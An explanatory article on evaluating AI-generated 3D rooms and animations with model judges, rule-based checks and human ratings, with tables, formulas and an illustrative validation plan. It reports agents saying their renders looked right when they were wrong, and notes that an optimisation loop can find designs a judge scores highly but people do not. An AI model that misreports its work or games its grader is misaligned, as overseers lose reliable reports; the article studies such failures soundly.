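A model can measure its work exactly and still score it wrongly. One request called for a sofa with wooden legs 150 mm long, plus casters. Claude Opus 5 built 102 mm wooden legs on 48 mm casters, measured their combined height as 150.0 mm, and passed its own work. The separate inspection measured only the wood and failed the sofa. The model had misread the requirement before it wrote the check, so more precise measurement couldn't have helped.

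Separate criteria help only if the judge scores each one independently. A longer description of a picture may be more complete but contain more invented details, so the completeness score must be able to rise while the accuracy score falls. A developer can test this by changing one quality at a time. If blurring a texture also lowers the score for layout, the judge is not scoring the two independently.

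### Rules that measure the scene

Ordinary software can answer some questions without a judge. *SceneCritic* (Sengupta, Ao and Cascante-Bonilla, 2026) evaluates a 3D room from its floor plan instead of from pictures. It uses statistics from about 8,300 indoor scenes and 61,530 photographs, such as how large beds usually are, which objects appear together and which way sofas face. It checks whether the furniture makes sense together and faces a sensible direction, and whether any pieces overlap.

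Sixteen people compared rooms made by different methods. SceneCritic agreed with them 94% of the time on easy rooms and 83% on complex ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging from rendered views, agreed 59% and 47% of the time. These percentages could come from as few as 17 or 18 comparisons per difficulty level, so they are imprecise, but the gap is large. Scores based on rendered views also changed with the camera angle, and one room got 75% from one view and 55% from another.

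Sengupta and colleagues then tested which kind of feedback best helps a model revise a room. The feedback came from one of three critics: a program that checked whether every object was present, inside the room and clear of the others; a language model that read the layout as text; or a VLM that saw rendered images. SceneCritic scored the revised rooms. Five models worked with all three critics, and the table compares the program with the VLM. Higher scores are better, including for overlap.

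| Model revising the room | Orientation: program | Orientation: images | Overlap: program | Overlap: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.7 | 55.8 | 98.9 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 48.1 | 49.1 | 91.3 | 88.2 |
| Holo1.5-72B | 48.7 | 50.2 | 90.0 | 85.1 |
| VL-Reasoner-72B | 42.1 | 44.0 | 95.4 | 87.2 |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 36.6 | 49.1 | 91.7 | 87.1 |

The program reduced overlap for all five models, and image feedback improved orientation for all five. This is expected, because the program checked overlap and ignored orientation. The language critic had the same strengths and weaknesses as the VLM, except that it made orientation worse for Holo1.5. On the overall average, image feedback beat the program only for Gemini and UI-Venus, although the paper calls it the most effective kind. Using rules for overlap and a VLM for orientation looks more promising than using one critic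 for everything, but the team did not test that combination.

*VibePrevisBench* (Chen, Diao and colleagues, 2026) combines rules with a judge. Agents write Blender programs for rough grey animations, which film-makers use to plan shots. Software compares each scene with hidden facts, such as that a person should stop walking between 3.9 and 4.9 seconds in. It also subtracts the credit that the same objects would earn if shuffled at random, much as kappa subtracts chance agreement. Gemini 4 then judges from the animation whether a viewer could recognise what passed the rules.

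The rules and the judge each detected errors that the other missed. One task called for riders filmed at eye level, but the agent put the camera high above them. The judge gave the video 95.5 out of 100, while the rules detected the wrong camera position. In another animation, a car was in the frame and turned as required, so the animation passed the rules, but the judge detected that the car was too small to recognise.

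Agents' opinions of their own animations were a poor substitute for either check. In 1,377 of 2,582 runs with comments, the agent said that its render looked right or matched the reference. Those runs had the wrong camera angle, camera movement or timing of events as often as the other runs did. Framing errors and wrong numbers of shots, which are visible at a glance, were only two or three percentage points less common in these runs. Viewing more images hardly helped. The third of runs in which agents viewed the most images had 3.3 times as many views as the third with the fewest, but scored a median of only 0.8 points higher after adjusting for task difficulty. Chen and colleagues recommend checking each requirement separately against the render.

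Rules can't measure beauty, mood or whether a viewer will understand a scene unless someone finds a reliable proxy. SceneCritic also treats what is common as correct, so it could penalise a sofa that deliberately faces a window. The hidden facts in the animation benchmark are an external reward, with a median of 408 checks per task, and nobody has written such facts for a user's new request. Checks for overlapping furniture, floating objects or empty frames don't have to be written for each request.

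### When do several judges help?

Combining judges has produced results that seem to conflict.

| Study | What the researchers combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koyama and colleagues | Caption judges, in an ensemble called Pomms | Less preference for particular models |
| Omar and colleagues | Labels from 13 models, by majority | With one style of prompt, a different picture changed 10.5% of labels; for single models the average was 17.1% |
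| Lyu and colleagues | Three judges of cultural values, by majority | Kappa with people of 0.15, against 0.30 for the best judge alone |
| Kumar and colleagues | Score probabilities from three judges | Average range of 3.14 points, against 2.85 for the best judge alone |

The first two studies measured errors specific to individual models, and pooling reduced them. If one of four judges scores its own work 8 points too high, the average of the four is only 2 points too high. The last two studies measured how well scores matched human judgments, and the pooled scores matched them less well than the best single judge's scores did.

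Whether an average beats the best judge depends on how much worse the other judges are and how similar their errors are. Take two judges whose errors have standard deviations of 1 and *k*, and a correlation of *ρ*. The error of their average has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{1 + k^2 + 2\rho k}}{2}$$

A value below 1 means that the average is better than the first judge alone.

| Second judge's error | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
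|---|---|---|---|
| The same size | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 times as large | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| Twice as large | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.43 |

Pooling two equally good judges always helps here, but only slightly if they make the same mistakes. Adding a judge whose errors are 1.5 times as large helps only if its mistakes are fairly independent of the first judge's. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best judge alone. If three judges are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time. This resembles the cultural-values test, where Gemini agreed with people much more than the other two judges did.

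The wider range in the last study needs a different explanation, because a program had learned from human scores how much weight to give each judge's probabilities, and it could have given the weaker judges none. With fifteen input numbers instead of five, the program may have fitted chance patterns in the human-rated sample.

A system without human ratings has no good way to tell which judge deserves more weight, but it can still use a second judge and send work to a person when the two disagree. This check misses errors that both judges make.

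### A validation plan for a new task

Suppose a developer has a system that designs 3D living rooms from written requests. A judge scores each draft from 1 to 5, and the system stops when a draft reaches 4. The developer wants to know whether that rule works. The results in the following plan are invented, but the sample sizes are realistic for a small team.

To collect the kind of work the judge will grade, the developer takes 50 requests and saves four drafts of each, including the small revisions that the loop makes. The developer uses half of the requests to choose the judge, the instructions and the pass mark, and the other half, with 100 draft rooms, for the test. All drafts of a request stay in the same half, because near-copies in both halves would make the test too easy.

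The developer can have three people rate all 200 rooms without seeing the judge's scores, for a total of 600 ratings. The developer correlates each person's ratings with the average of the other two, then correlates the judge's scores with those same averages. If the people's correlation is 0.70 and the judge's is 0.60, the judge is somewhat worse than a typical rater. The developer also counts the rooms that the judge would pass but people rated below 4. The same ratings can be used to compute conformal intervals, which show how much can be learned from a single score.

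The judge scores the 100 test rooms three times with the same instructions, then once with each of two new wordings, for a total of 500 calls. If 6% of pass-or-fail verdicts change between reruns and 15% change between wordings, the developer should average over several wordings. If the system compares drafts in pairs, the developer also reverses their order.

**The developer can test the judge with planted failures.** They take 30 good rooms and make a copy of each with a requested object missing. Other sets of copies have a lamp floating in the air, chairs facing the wall, or a hole in the back of the sofa that the standard views don't show. Another 30 copies have harmless changes, such as a different cushion colour where the request didn't specify one. Showing the judge a room made for a different request tests whether it uses the pictures at all.

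Catching all 30 copies with a given fault doesn't prove that the judge never misses it. A judge that misses a share *m* of such faults catches all 30 with probability

$$(1-m)^{30}$$

A judge that misses 9.5% of faults (*m* = 0.095) still has a 5% chance of a perfect result, so a perfect result doesn't rule out a miss rate that high. If the judge misses the hole in the sofa, the developer should add a rear view or a program check before trying new instructions.

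**Fresh human ratings are needed after optimisation.** The developer now fixes the procedure and runs the loop on 50 new requests. Three new people rate the first and delivered drafts of each room in random order, without knowing which is which. Old ratings can't replace this step because the loop may have found unrated designs that the judge scores highly.

Suppose the average gain over 50 requests is 0.8 points in the judge's scores and 0.3 in human ratings. If the change in the human rating has a standard deviation of 1 across requests, the standard error is 1/√50, or 0.14, and the 95% interval for the human gain runs from about 0.02 to 0.58. The revisions probably helped, but by less than the judge's scores suggest, and the developer should report the human figure.

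The two rounds require 900 ratings, or 15 hours of work at one minute per rating. The developer can reuse the rated rooms whenever the provider updates the model, but must collect new human ratings for a new kind of request, such as kitchens or gardens.
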